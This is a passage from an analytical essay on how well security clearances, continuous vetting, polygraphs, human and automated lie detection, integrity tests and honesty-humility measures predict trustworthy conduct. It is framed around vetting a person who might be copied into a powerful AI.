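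The review also found that the guidelines, with some exceptions, cover signs of risk but not the qualities that lead someone to protect secrets well. Yet the 1995 presidential order behind them calls for evidence that "affirmatively indicates" ten good qualities, including honesty, discretion and sound judgment. Only one of the ten, American citizenship, can be verified directly. On loyalty, the guidelines state, "There is no positive test for allegiance." Adjudicators are supposed to select people who show these qualities, but in practice they reject people who show signs of risk, much as commanders do on nuclear bases.

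ODNI nevertheless concluded that the guidelines were sound. It allowed three ways to validate an indicator. It preferred statistical evidence, but accepted long experience where there were no statistics, and an argument from a self-evident premise where there was neither. Relying on experience is a problem because adjudicators, like commanders on nuclear bases, rarely find out whether they were right.

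No study published since seems to have filled the gap. In one of the larger attempts to analyse clearance data, Miller collected 20,514 appeal decisions from 1996 to 2016, tagged each with the guidelines and behaviours involved, and tested which of these were associated with winning or losing. Such a study can show that judges tend to rule against people who lied on the form, but not that those people are more likely to leak.

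The missing study would be hard to do well, because spies are so rare. Suppose that out of a million clearance holders, 20 spy and 100,000 have had serious debts, and that debt triples the risk of spying. Five of the spies would then be debtors and 15 would not. Refusing every debtor would turn away 99,995 people who would never have spied, and would still let in three-quarters of the spies. Debt would predict spying but be nearly useless for picking out spies. Lesser offences are far more common, so a study of mishandled documents could have been done decades ago.

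### A prediction or a verdict

One reply is that a clearance should not be judged by whether it predicts betrayal. The review distinguishes between a clearance as a prediction and as a verdict under policy. A prediction is right or wrong depending on what the person later does, while a verdict is right if the official applied the rules properly to the facts. Similarly, a judge who acquits for lack of evidence has done nothing wrong if the defendant later commits a crime. ODNI describes the adjudicator's aim as assessing how likely someone is to compromise security, but it also states that nobody can reasonably expect adjudicators to clear only people who will stay loyal. It expects them to assess the file against defined criteria, competently and without bias.

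On the second view, some rules don't need evidence that they predict betrayal. The consultants did not review research on the guideline about mishandling protected information, because asking whether breaking security rules is relevant to security would be circular. A government can likewise deny a clearance to someone who lies to its investigators without first showing that liars leak more often, because vetting cannot work if applicants may deceive it. Policy also partly determines who needs vetting. Members of Congress and Supreme Court justices are exempt, although nobody has shown that they pose less risk than people who must be vetted, such as radar engineers.

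This is a good defence of particular rules, and I would not expect any clearance system to do without it. But it means that a clearance certifies only that someone met the government's conditions. That is a fair basis for giving someone a job, especially when there are also guards, locks and auditors. Anyone choosing a person to copy into a powerful AI would want to know what the copy will do, which they can't learn from a clearance decision.

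### Oppenheimer

Verdicts also depend on who writes the policy and who applies it. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, held hearings on whether he should keep his clearance. A three-man board concluded that he was loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against letting him keep it. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one, citing defects of character and his association with communists.

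The complaint against Oppenheimer had some substance. In 1943 he told security officers a false story about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union, partly to shield a friend, and he was still seeing that friend ten years later. Lying to security officers would trouble an adjudicator today. But he had also argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the board's majority held his attitude against him. The commissioners in the majority denied that his opinions had influenced their decision. Henry Smyth, who dissented, found no sign in the whole record that Oppenheimer had given away a secret.

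In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules, and that its leaders seemed less concerned with protecting secrets than with discrediting him in the debate over nuclear weapons.

Oppenheimer was loyal to his country and kept its secrets, but he did not conform. At his security hearings, officials treated his nonconformity as a reason to doubt his loyalty and discretion. Klaus Fuchs, by contrast, was a quiet, hard-working physicist in the same wartime laboratory who passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A panel choosing someone to copy would find it even harder to separate disagreement from bad character, because it would be judging that person's views about the future of humanity.

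### Checking all the time

Ruth's file describes her as she was when the adjudicator read it. Under the old system, investigators reviewed cleared people again only every five to ten years, depending on clearance level, so problems that arose in between could go unnoticed. In March 2018 the government began the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform, which replaces those periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Computers check cleared people against criminal, financial and other records as new entries appear. A match produces an alert, someone confirms that it concerns the right person, and serious alerts go to an adjudicator. If Ruth stopped paying her credit cards again, DCSA could learn of it within months.

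By fiscal 2025 DCSA had about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting. Checks after appointment already accounted for much of the total number of denials and revocations several years earlier. DCSA's *Clearance Working Group Update* (2021) attributes nearly half of some 2,500 such decisions to monitoring alerts, incident reports and requests from employing organisations, and the rest to initial investigations and scheduled reinvestigations.

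ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2026) describes the reform as in full swing at the start of the year, though some organisations had yet to adopt it, and asks whether it is producing measurable results. In another ClearanceJobs report, contractors complained that nobody could tell them when an alert would be resolved. Some people with open alerts keep working in trusted posts, then find that the alert stops them from moving to a new project.

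Continuous vetting addresses one weakness of the old system, which detected changes too late, but it does not make the criteria more valid. Automated checks cover much the same arrests and debts that investigators always looked for, only sooner, and a spy who pays his bills and avoids trouble with the police will not set off an alert. Continuous vetting could, however, make the missing study much easier. The government now holds an entry file and a dated record of later trouble for millions of people, and could test whether the file predicts the trouble if it first fixed the errors GAO found in its data.

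The 13 guidelines cover people who need access to classified information or hold sensitive posts in or for the government, so they don't apply to most staff at the leading AI companies. An engineer at an AI company who works on a classified contract would go through the same process as Ruth, but a colleague who trains the company's most powerful model for commercial sale would not need a clearance for that work, however much damage she could do by stealing the model or tampering with it. Her employer can run its own checks, but the guidelines do not require it to.

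## Can lie detectors and interviews find a person who is hiding something?

Some government agencies use a polygraph, or lie detector, to try to uncover secrets that background checks miss. It records a person's bodily reactions to questions. According to ClearanceJobs, US law bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a polygraph test, so an AI company generally could not use one, though it could still interview people.

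### What a polygraph records

The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating. None of these is a direct sign of lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a body that advises the US government on science, explains that examiners compare a person's reactions to different kinds of questions.

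Suppose Ruth, the radar engineer, has held her clearance for some years and applies for a post that requires a polygraph. The examiner first goes through the questions with her. He may ask her to lie about something trivial and then convince her that the machine detected the lie, sometimes by using a trick. In the test itself, some questions are about spying or leaking. Others, such as whether she has ever stolen a small object from work, are for comparison, and he expects them to make almost anyone uneasy. The theory is that a spy will react more to the questions about spying, and a loyal employee to the comparison questions. If Ruth is loyal, she can deny spying with a clear conscience, but she has probably taken a pen home at some point.

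An honest person may also react strongly to an accusation of spying. The Council cites evidence that truthful people can produce the reactions examiners expect of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think them guilty.

### Asking about a crime and asking about a life

Police questioning a suspect about a robbery know that it happened and can ask a question with a clear answer, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" They can also test for concealed knowledge by listing several ways into a burgled house and seeing whether the suspect reacts most to the one the burglar used. This test requires an event whose details the examiner knows, so it doesn't work for general screening.

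Ruth's examiner doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so he has to ask broad questions, such as whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Perhaps she once told her former husband the name of a project. If she thinks that counts and says no, she will feel like a liar, but if it doesn't occur to her that it might, she will answer calmly. The Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging such answers.

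Screening an applicant also requires predicting future behavior. Even if a test proved that a man had lied about taking drugs, someone would still have to show that people who tell that lie are more likely to spy. The prediction is even harder for a candidate whom engineers might copy into a powerful AI. He may sincerely believe that he would use great power well, and if he is wrong, no lie detector could reveal the mistake because he is not lying.

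### Ten spies among ten thousand

The Council's committee found 57 studies good enough to help it estimate how accurate polygraphs are. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main American science funders normally require. The committee concluded that, among people with no training in beating the test, polygraphs can separate lies from truth about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought they were almost certainly less accurate in screening. People can also train to affect their results.

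To show what this means in practice, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee considered that better than anyone could expect of a real polygraph. It then worked out the results for a sensitive setting, which catches most spies, and a strict one, which fails people only on stronger evidence:

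| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

Each row adds up to ten spies and 9,990 loyal staff. The sensitive setting flags 16% of the loyal staff. The strict setting flags only 0.4% of them but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies 99.5% of people correctly, while an agency that passed everyone without testing them would be right about 99.9%.

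The committee found both options unacceptable and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually send patients who test positive for a more accurate one. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the committee advised that a failed polygraph should at most prompt an investigation.

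### What Bayes' rule adds

Bayes' rule gives the same results from three numbers, and shows how they would change in a different group of people. It is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here the base rate of spies is 0.001. On the sensitive setting, a spy has a 0.8 chance of failing and a loyal employee a 0.16 chance. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is therefore:

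(0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.005

The top of the fraction is the share of all employees who are spies and fail the test, and the bottom is the share who fail for any reason. The result is about one in 200, which matches the 8 spies among 1,606 failures in the table. After failing, Ruth is five times as likely to be a spy as she was before the test, but she is still almost certainly loyal.

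For someone who passes, the sum uses the chances of passing, 0.2 for a spy and 0.84 for a loyal employee:

(0.001 × 0.2) ÷ (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.84) ≈ 0.00024

A pass lowers the estimated chance that someone is a spy from 0.1% to 0.024%, or about one in 4,200. That cuts the risk by three-quarters, which is a real improvement if an agency is hiring thousands of people. The absolute drop is small, though, and no test could have lowered the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, because it was only 0.1% to begin with. In a group where 30% were spies, the same pass would lower the estimate to about 9%. A pass is less informative on the strict setting, where it lowers the estimate only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245.

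A panel choosing a template would reject anyone who failed, so it would need to know how much a pass lowers the risk of betrayal. If it wanted that risk to be below one in a million, a candidate who started at one in 1,000 would still be far over the limit after passing. Testing him again would help only if the second test did not repeat the first one's mistakes. The starting figure would also be a guess, since nobody knows how many people would betray a trust of this kind.

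### The argument over accuracy since 2003

Two reviews disagree about whether the science has improved. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, concluded that research quality had changed little and that the 2003 findings still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, were more favourable. They combined 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between test results and the truth. In a sample of 11 typical studies, 86% of the conclusive results were correct. Tests were also slightly more accurate when people had more at stake, which counts against the criticism that laboratory experiments overstate the polygraph's accuracy.

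Researchers in the field studies usually learn who was guilty from a confession, a weakness that Honts and colleagues acknowledge. Examiners press for a confession when someone fails the test, so a guilty person who passes may go home and never appear in the data. Two studies that established guilt another way got similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

Even if 0.69 is right, it is a poor guide to how well the test would screen for spies. At the error rates of the Council's sensitive setting, the correlation between result and truth would be 0.64 in a group where half the people were lying, but only about 0.06 among 10,000 employees with ten spies. The error rates are the same in both groups, and only the base rate differs. Honts and colleagues themselves describe the base rate in national security screening as likely to be very low.

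### Computers as lie detectors

Other researchers have long tried to replace the examiner with software. One such paper, *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, cites examiners' biases and fatigue as reasons to let a program score polygraph charts. Better scoring could make results more consistent, but it could not tell a spy's fear from an innocent person's if both produce the same chart.

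A larger body of research analyses only what people say or write. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of this research in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and pooled results from 3,653 computer models. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Large language models did no better than older methods. People who analyse statements with systematic checklists reach about 70%, so there seems to be a ceiling at 70–75%.

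The data may be part of the problem. Researchers could verify each statement in only 12% of the studies, and the most common subject was fake reviews. Studies with better data might give a different figure, though not necessarily a higher one. If software correctly classified 74.4% of spies and the same share of loyal staff, it would catch about seven of the Council's ten spies and flag about 2,560 loyal employees.

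More capable models have not solved this either. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising true statements but poor at recognising lies. A model that tends to believe people would be a bad choice for a screening panel, because the panel's worst mistake is to believe someone who is lying.

### How governments use the polygraph now

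After the 2003 review, the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs for general screening without a specific cause, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes a cut in testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. The Defense Department, by contrast, more than doubled its testing over the decade to 2011.

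Agencies also use the polygraph to look for leakers. In the summer of 2026, investigators tested several dozen people, including some of the highest-ranking American officers, after details of weapons stockpiles reached the press. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) cites two sources who said nobody failed the questions about leaking. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports on testing among the staff who support the country's most senior officers.

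The polygraph should work better for questions about a particular leak than for general screening. But on the Council's sensitive setting, about eight of 50 innocent people would fail. If nobody failed, the examiners may have used something closer to the strict setting, or talked through suspicious reactions until they were satisfied. On the strict setting, four out of five leakers would pass, so if everyone passed, that would be weak evidence that the leaker was not in the group. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years with the CIA, warns against the certainty that such tests appear to convey.

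Officials also disagree about what should follow a failed test. Jones, in *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, describes a 2017 rule that forbids agencies to refuse or revoke a clearance solely because of a polygraph result, which fits the Council's advice. But the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) criticised the Drug Enforcement Administration for how it handled polygraph results, and identified staff and contractors who had "indicated deception" and still received access to classified information.

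### Admissions and deterrence

Defenders of the polygraph argue that it can help with screening even if it is inaccurate, because people who think it will expose them may confess, and some who have something to hide may never apply.

There is good evidence that people confess during polygraph tests. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) describes a Defense Department study of 43,434 examinations that counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct, or about one for every 11 tests. They ranged from minor security lapses to serious crimes, and the department said most would otherwise have stayed unknown. US Customs and Border Protection tested about 33,000 applicants between 2013 and 2016. *Most Complaints about CBP's Polygraph Program Are Ambiguous or Unfounded* (2018), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that applicants admitted something disqualifying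 in 26% of cases, including one in which the applicant admitted to being an accessory to murder.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the machine. DHS OIG (2017) found that the border agency had completed more than 2,300 tests on people who had already made significant admissions. Some of them might have admitted as much in any searching interview, but others may have done so because they knew the test was coming. A fair trial would give similar applicants an equally long interview without a polygraph and compare the number of admissions. Neither agency's figures include such a comparison.

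Pressure can also produce false confessions. According to Honts and colleagues, a court case revealed an FBI policy of treating inconclusive test results as signs of deception. By one of their calculations, 83% of innocent people tested under this policy would face interrogation.

Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody counts the people who decide not to apply. The Council thought that polygraphs probably did deter some people, and noted that this effect depends on people believing the machine works, whether or not it does. It also warned that officials who share this belief may relax other precautions. For an agency that hires thousands of people, the admissions applicants make may be enough to justify the testing. A panel choosing one person to copy would gain less, because it most needs to catch a candidate who has a serious secret and does not confess.

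### Human judges

Most people who vet others have no lie detector and rely on their own impressions. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the judges scored 54%. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

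Bond and DePaulo point out that this level of accuracy beats chance by a respectable margin compared with many effects in social psychology. But it is almost useless for screening. If one candidate in 1,000 is a spy, and a judge with these error rates believes a candidate's denial, the chance that the candidate is a spy falls only to about one in 1,150.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises research in which police officers did not detect lies significantly better than other people. This may be because liars give away very little or because observers look for the wrong things. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examined both explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so a confident, capable liar would have an advantage. Honest candidates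 may be at a disadvantage, since Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed.

These studies excluded judges who already knew the speaker, so they do not show how well a commander can tell whether a lieutenant he has worked with for two years is lying. They also gave the judges no evidence to check the statements against, whereas an investigator can compare Ruth's account with her bank records. Interviewers can also improve accuracy by making lying more mentally demanding, for example by asking for a story in reverse order. Loconte and colleagues cite a review in which such methods raised accuracy from 56% to 71%. But the reverse-order technique requires an account of events, and a panel would often be asking about a candidate's intentions.

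### Why good hiring interviews are not lie detectors

Psychologists who study hiring have a much higher opinion of structured interviews than of lie detectors. Interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. Researchers have usually put the validity of these interviews for predicting job performance at about 0.4 to 0.5, which makes them one of the better selection methods and clearly better than unstructured interviews.

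Job performance, however, usually means a supervisor's rating of someone's work. A spy has a strong reason to work hard, because good work protects his access. An interview that accurately predicted the job performance of the spy Klaus Fuchs would have counted in his favour.

A structured interview can also predict job performance without catching any lies. A candidate who invents a story about rescuing a failing project may still show that he knows how to rescue one, and an able candidate who wanted power for bad reasons might get an excellent score. To find out whether these interviews detect concealment, researchers would have to interview people whose secrets they already knew, score them in the usual way, and see whether those with something to hide scored lower.

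## Do honesty tests predict honest conduct at work?

Employers use integrity tests to avoid hiring people who will steal, cheat or skip work. The psychologist Paul Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* traces the early tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s. Interest in them grew after the federal government banned most private polygraph testing in 1988. The Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990; reprinted in the American Polygraph Association's journal, 1990), estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used them, mainly to hire shop assistants and other less-skilled staff.

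Researchers have compared the scores with people's conduct hundreds of times, which nobody seems to have done with the findings of security clearance investigations.

### Two ways to ask about honesty

The supermarket manager with 100 applicants could buy an overt test, which asks openly about theft. One item might read, "A cashier eats a sandwich without paying for it. Should the shop dismiss her?" An applicant who would let the cashier off gets a lower score. Overt tests also ask how common theft is, how easy it would be and whether the applicant has thought about it. Some ask what the applicant has stolen. The idea is that people who steal tend to see stealing as normal and excusable.

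Or she could buy a disguised test, which measures personality traits that tend to go with misconduct, such as thrill-seeking or trouble with authority. It might ask applicants to mark "I get bored when I know what I'll be doing next week" true or false. The Office of Technology Assessment collected real examples, including "how often do you blush?" and "do you make your bed?" Few applicants could say how a test scores questions like these, while most can guess the right answer to the one about the sandwich.

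Sackett also describes a rarer type, the conditional reasoning test, which looks like a logic exercise. One question is why American cars have become more reliable. An applicant can answer that carmakers used to know less about reliability, or that they once built bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts. People who choose the second answer may be quick to see hostility in others, which makes it easier to justify retaliating.

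### The 1993 estimate

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, pooled 665 validity coefficients (correlations between test scores and the outcomes the tests are meant to predict). They estimated that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41, which was not far below that of the best selection methods known at the time.

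Their technical report from the year before, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), shows how much the answer depends on which studies one counts. The figure of 0.41 comes from only 23 coefficients, covering 6,674 people who took a test as applicants and were later rated by their supervisors. This is the best design because it matches how an employer would use the test. Most researchers had tested existing staff instead.

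For counterproductive work behaviour, the average validity was 0.47, but individual results varied widely. The average was 0.58 when researchers asked people what they had done wrong, and 0.32 when they used outside evidence such as dismissals and supervisors' reports. Ones and colleagues had suspected that the tests would work less well in complex jobs, where people might be better at faking or at hiding what they did. But the 21 coefficients from such jobs averaged 0.68, a result they treated as tentative because it covered only 2,246 people.

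### What the corrections do

Ones and colleagues got all of these figures by adjusting the observed correlations upwards to allow for two problems. In the studies that gave the test first and measured job performance later, for example, the average correlation was 0.19 before the adjustment and 0.31 after it.

One problem is that measures of job performance are unreliable. Two supervisors who rate the same cashier will often disagree, and random errors in the ratings hide part of any link with the test. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that repeating the measurement would always give the same answer. Ones and colleagues put the reliability of their performance measures at 0.54. To correct for it, they divided by the square root:

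0.19 ÷ √0.54 ≈ 0.26

The other problem is range restriction. If the manager hires only high scorers, she never finds out how the low scorers would have behaved. The cashiers she can observe all have similar scores, so the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all 100 applicants. Ones and colleagues estimated that scores among the people in a typical study were 81% as spread out as scores among applicants. If *r* is the correlation so far and *k* is 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23, a standard formula gives:

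*rk* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1)) ≈ 0.31

Both corrections are reasonable in principle. An employer cares about how well a cashier works, not about one supervisor's opinion of her. But the first correction assumes the errors in the ratings are random. If supervisors tend to overrate charming people, and charming people also do well on the test, the correction enlarges that bias along with the real effect. The second requires knowing how much narrower the range of scores was, which most studies do not report.

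### The dispute of 2012

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, started again with stricter rules about which studies to include. They pooled 104 studies, about half of them by test publishers, and got much lower figures. These are their estimates after correcting for unreliable criteria:

| What the test had to predict | Validity |
|---|---|
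| Job performance, all studies | 0.15 |
| Job performance, test publishers' studies | 0.27 |
| Job performance, other researchers' studies | 0.12 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, all measures | 0.32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, people's own reports | 0.42 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, company records | 0.15 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, other people's reports | 0.11 |

The publishers' results were more than twice as good as everyone else's, which looks like bias. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) replied that other explanations were possible and even likely. For instance, publishers might have had better access to employers' data. Ones and her coauthors also objected that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used only part of the available evidence, counted some scales that were not integrity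 tests, and handled range restriction badly.

In the publishers' own reply, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) questioned the coding and the corrections. They also objected to the exclusion of several kinds of research, including comparisons between groups known to differ in honesty and studies that track a whole company's losses before and after it adopts a test.

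There were good reasons to leave those studies out. The Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that most of the group comparisons were between convicted criminals and job applicants, and a convict may have little in common with a shop assistant who pilfers. In one of the company studies, the biggest fall in stock losses came within two months of a switch from polygraphs to integrity tests. Unless staff turnover was extraordinarily high, that was too soon for better hiring to have caused it.

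Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their inclusion criteria. Some of the excluded studies compared the tests with polygraph results, with corrected validities as high as 0.80. Agreement with a polygraph is poor evidence of honest conduct because polygraphs are often wrong.

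Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why the two teams disagreed. They compared the most similar and relevant evidence, which came from studies that tested applicants and later measured their conduct without relying on self-reports. They concluded that the difference was probably not due to chance, the corrections or the rules for excluding studies. But neither team had published a full list of its individual estimates, so nobody could trace the cause.

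The dispute therefore remains open. Someone filling a dangerous post should probably use the lower figures, because overrating a weak test would do more harm than underrating a good one.

### Admitted theft and recorded theft

The 2012 results depend most on the choice of criterion. The tests predicted self-reported misconduct quite well (0.42) but predicted misconduct in employers' records only weakly (0.15).

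Part of the explanation is that a self-report has the same weakness as the test. Suppose two cashiers both steal. The frank one writes on the test that most people take things now and then, and later tells a researcher about her thefts. The guarded one gives perfect answers both times. In the data, the frank cashier has a low score and admitted thefts, while the guarded one has a high score and no thefts. Both cases seem to confirm that the test works, even though it missed a thief. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that it is odd to use confessions to identify dishonest people, since confessing is honest.

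Company records have the opposite weakness, because most theft never reaches them. In a survey of more than 9,000 employees in three American cities, 35% of retail staff admitted to some kind of theft or fraud against their employer. Most had misused the staff discount, but 6.6% of retail staff had taken merchandise. If high and low scorers are equally good at escaping detection, unrecorded theft makes a test look less accurate than it is. But an applicant who is careful enough to give the right answers may also be careful enough to steal without being caught, and would then be wrongly counted as an honest employee whom the test had correctly identified.

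One study of a large group shows what this means in practice. An employer gave an overt test to 3,790 people and hired them whatever their scores. It later dismissed 91 of them for dishonesty:

| | Dismissed for dishonesty | Not dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 75 | 2,145 | 2,220 |
| Passed the test | 16 | 1,554 | 1,570 |

Of the people who failed the test, 3.4% were dismissed for dishonesty, compared with 1.0% of those who passed. If the employer had hired only those who passed, it would have avoided 75 of the 91 dismissals. It would also have turned away 59% of its recruits, nearly all of whom it never caught doing anything wrong. The correlation between failing and dismissal is only about 0.08, because dismissals were rare.

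The test's publisher ran this study, and test publishers ran all five theft studies that the Office of Technology Assessment examined. The Office concluded that research had not clearly shown whether integrity tests can predict dishonesty. The industry disagreed, and in *Integrity Testing*, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) warned that the Office's paper could mislead businesses and state legislatures.

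### What a validity of 0.15 buys

Suppose that half of a company's staff misbehave in some way during the year, and that half of them count as high scorers on an integrity test. If the test were useless, 50 in 100 high scorers would misbehave and so would 50 in 100 low scorers. With a validity of 0.15, about 42 in 100 high scorers would misbehave and about 58 in 100 low scorers. With a validity of 0.42, the figures would be 29 and 71. (To work these out, halve the validity, then subtract it from 50% for the high scorers and add it for the low scorers.)

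Even on the more pessimistic estimate, a company that hires 100 high scorers instead of 100 people at random would have about eight fewer who misbehave. That is a worthwhile gain from a questionnaire that a machine can mark. Sackett likewise frames the case for integrity tests as whether a workforce chosen with a test behaves better than one chosen without it.

A high scorer, though, still has a 42% chance of misbehaving, compared with 50% for a candidate picked at random. The manager could reasonably use the test to fill 50 cashier jobs, but a cashier's score is not a good reason to give him the keys to the safe.

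### The 2022 re-estimate

In 2022 Sackett and colleagues revised the validity estimates for most common selection methods. The validity estimate for integrity tests as predictors of job performance fell from 0.41 to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the changes.

Their main criticism was that researchers had been correcting too much for range restriction. About 80% of the studies test existing staff, whom the employer hired by some other method. Scores among those staff are usually about as spread out as scores among applicants, so they need little correction, but researchers had applied the large corrections they had worked out from studies of applicants.

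Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, but only if the employer's old selection method gave results very similar to the new test's and the employer had hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They think it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

They also stress that validity varies widely between workplaces. If the average is 0.31, about one workplace in ten would have a validity below 0.05, which is close to useless. An employer who buys a test doesn't know in advance whether its workplace is one of them.

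The new estimates are partly favorable to integrity tests, because the figures for most other methods fell as well. When Sackett and colleagues combined six methods to predict job performance, the weight for integrity tests rose from 0.16 to 0.28 with the new estimates, second only to structured interviews. This supports one of the publishers' complaints, that critics judge the tests in isolation when employers use them alongside other evidence.

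But the re-estimate covers only job performance, so it does not show how well the tests predict misconduct. Supervisors may or may not consider honesty in an overall rating, and Sackett and colleagues point out that studies often fail to record what the rating included.

### Applicants who fake

Job applicants can work out that they shouldn't endorse stealing. Sackett reports that when researchers ask people to fake their answers, scores rise substantially on both overt and disguised tests. Conditional reasoning tests are harder to fake, but only while applicants don't know what the questions are for.

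Real applicants do not all fake so thoroughly, and the tests still have some validity in hiring. Ones and colleagues found that scores predicted supervisors' later ratings better among applicants (0.41) than among existing staff (0.26), although applicants have more reason to fake.

Newer evidence on personality tests in general is less reassuring. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared the validity of tests taken by people with little to gain from a good score and by job applicants. In matched studies, validity was 0.27 for the low-stakes group and 0.12 for applicants. The gap was smaller in unmatched studies, at 0.17 and 0.13. They conclude that faking substantially reduces validity, and advise employers to treat results from low-stakes settings as provisional. They also recommend tests that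 are harder to fake, such as those that make people choose between statements.

Faking does the most damage when an employer hires only the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them fake perfect scores. If the employer rejects the bottom 200 and hires everyone else, the fakers make up about 6% of those hired. If it hires only the top 100, they could fill half the places. The problem would be worse for a panel seeking the single highest scorer among a million candidates. People would also have far more reason to fake for the chance to become a powerful AI than for a supermarket job.

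### Honesty as a personality trait

Some psychologists have tried to measure honesty as a general trait. The HEXACO model describes personality using six broad traits. One of these, honesty-humility, is the tendency to be genuine and fair in dealing with others, and it has four parts: sincerity, fairness, avoidance of greed, and modesty. In *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance*, Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues compared the HEXACO traits with the older and better-known "Big Five" and found that honesty-humility had the strongest relation to misconduct at work.

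Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, pooled 27 studies of 8,875 people and found that those who scored higher on honesty-humility engaged in less misconduct. The correlation was −0.35, or −0.42 after correcting for unreliable measurement. Of the trait's four parts, fairness had the strongest correlation with misconduct, at −0.52, followed by sincerity at −0.36, modesty at −0.30 and avoidance of greed at −0.25. Fairness alone explained 19% of the variation in misconduct, compared with 24% for all six HEXACO traits together.

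These are strong results for a personality trait, but they resemble the self-report results for integrity tests and probably share their weakness. The fairness questions ask about willingness to cheat, and the studies mostly measured misconduct with questionnaires asking people whether they had broken rules. Someone who hides a willingness to cheat is likely to hide past misconduct too. Pletzer and colleagues found weaker correlations for honesty-humility when researchers measured the trait and the misconduct at different times.

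Honesty-humility also overlaps with what overt tests measure. Marcus, Lee and Ashton (2007) studied 853 employees and students in Canada and Germany, and found that honesty-humility was more important than the Big Five in explaining why overt tests work. The Big Five were more important for disguised tests. A panel that used both an overt test and a measure of honesty-humility might therefore learn little more than it would from either one alone.

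Modesty and avoidance of greed were the weakest predictors of misconduct at work, although they seem the most useful parts for choosing a template because they seem to describe someone who would not want to rule over others. This may only mean that greed for power has little to do with misconduct such as lateness. Only a few laboratory experiments have tested whether honesty scores predict what people do with power.

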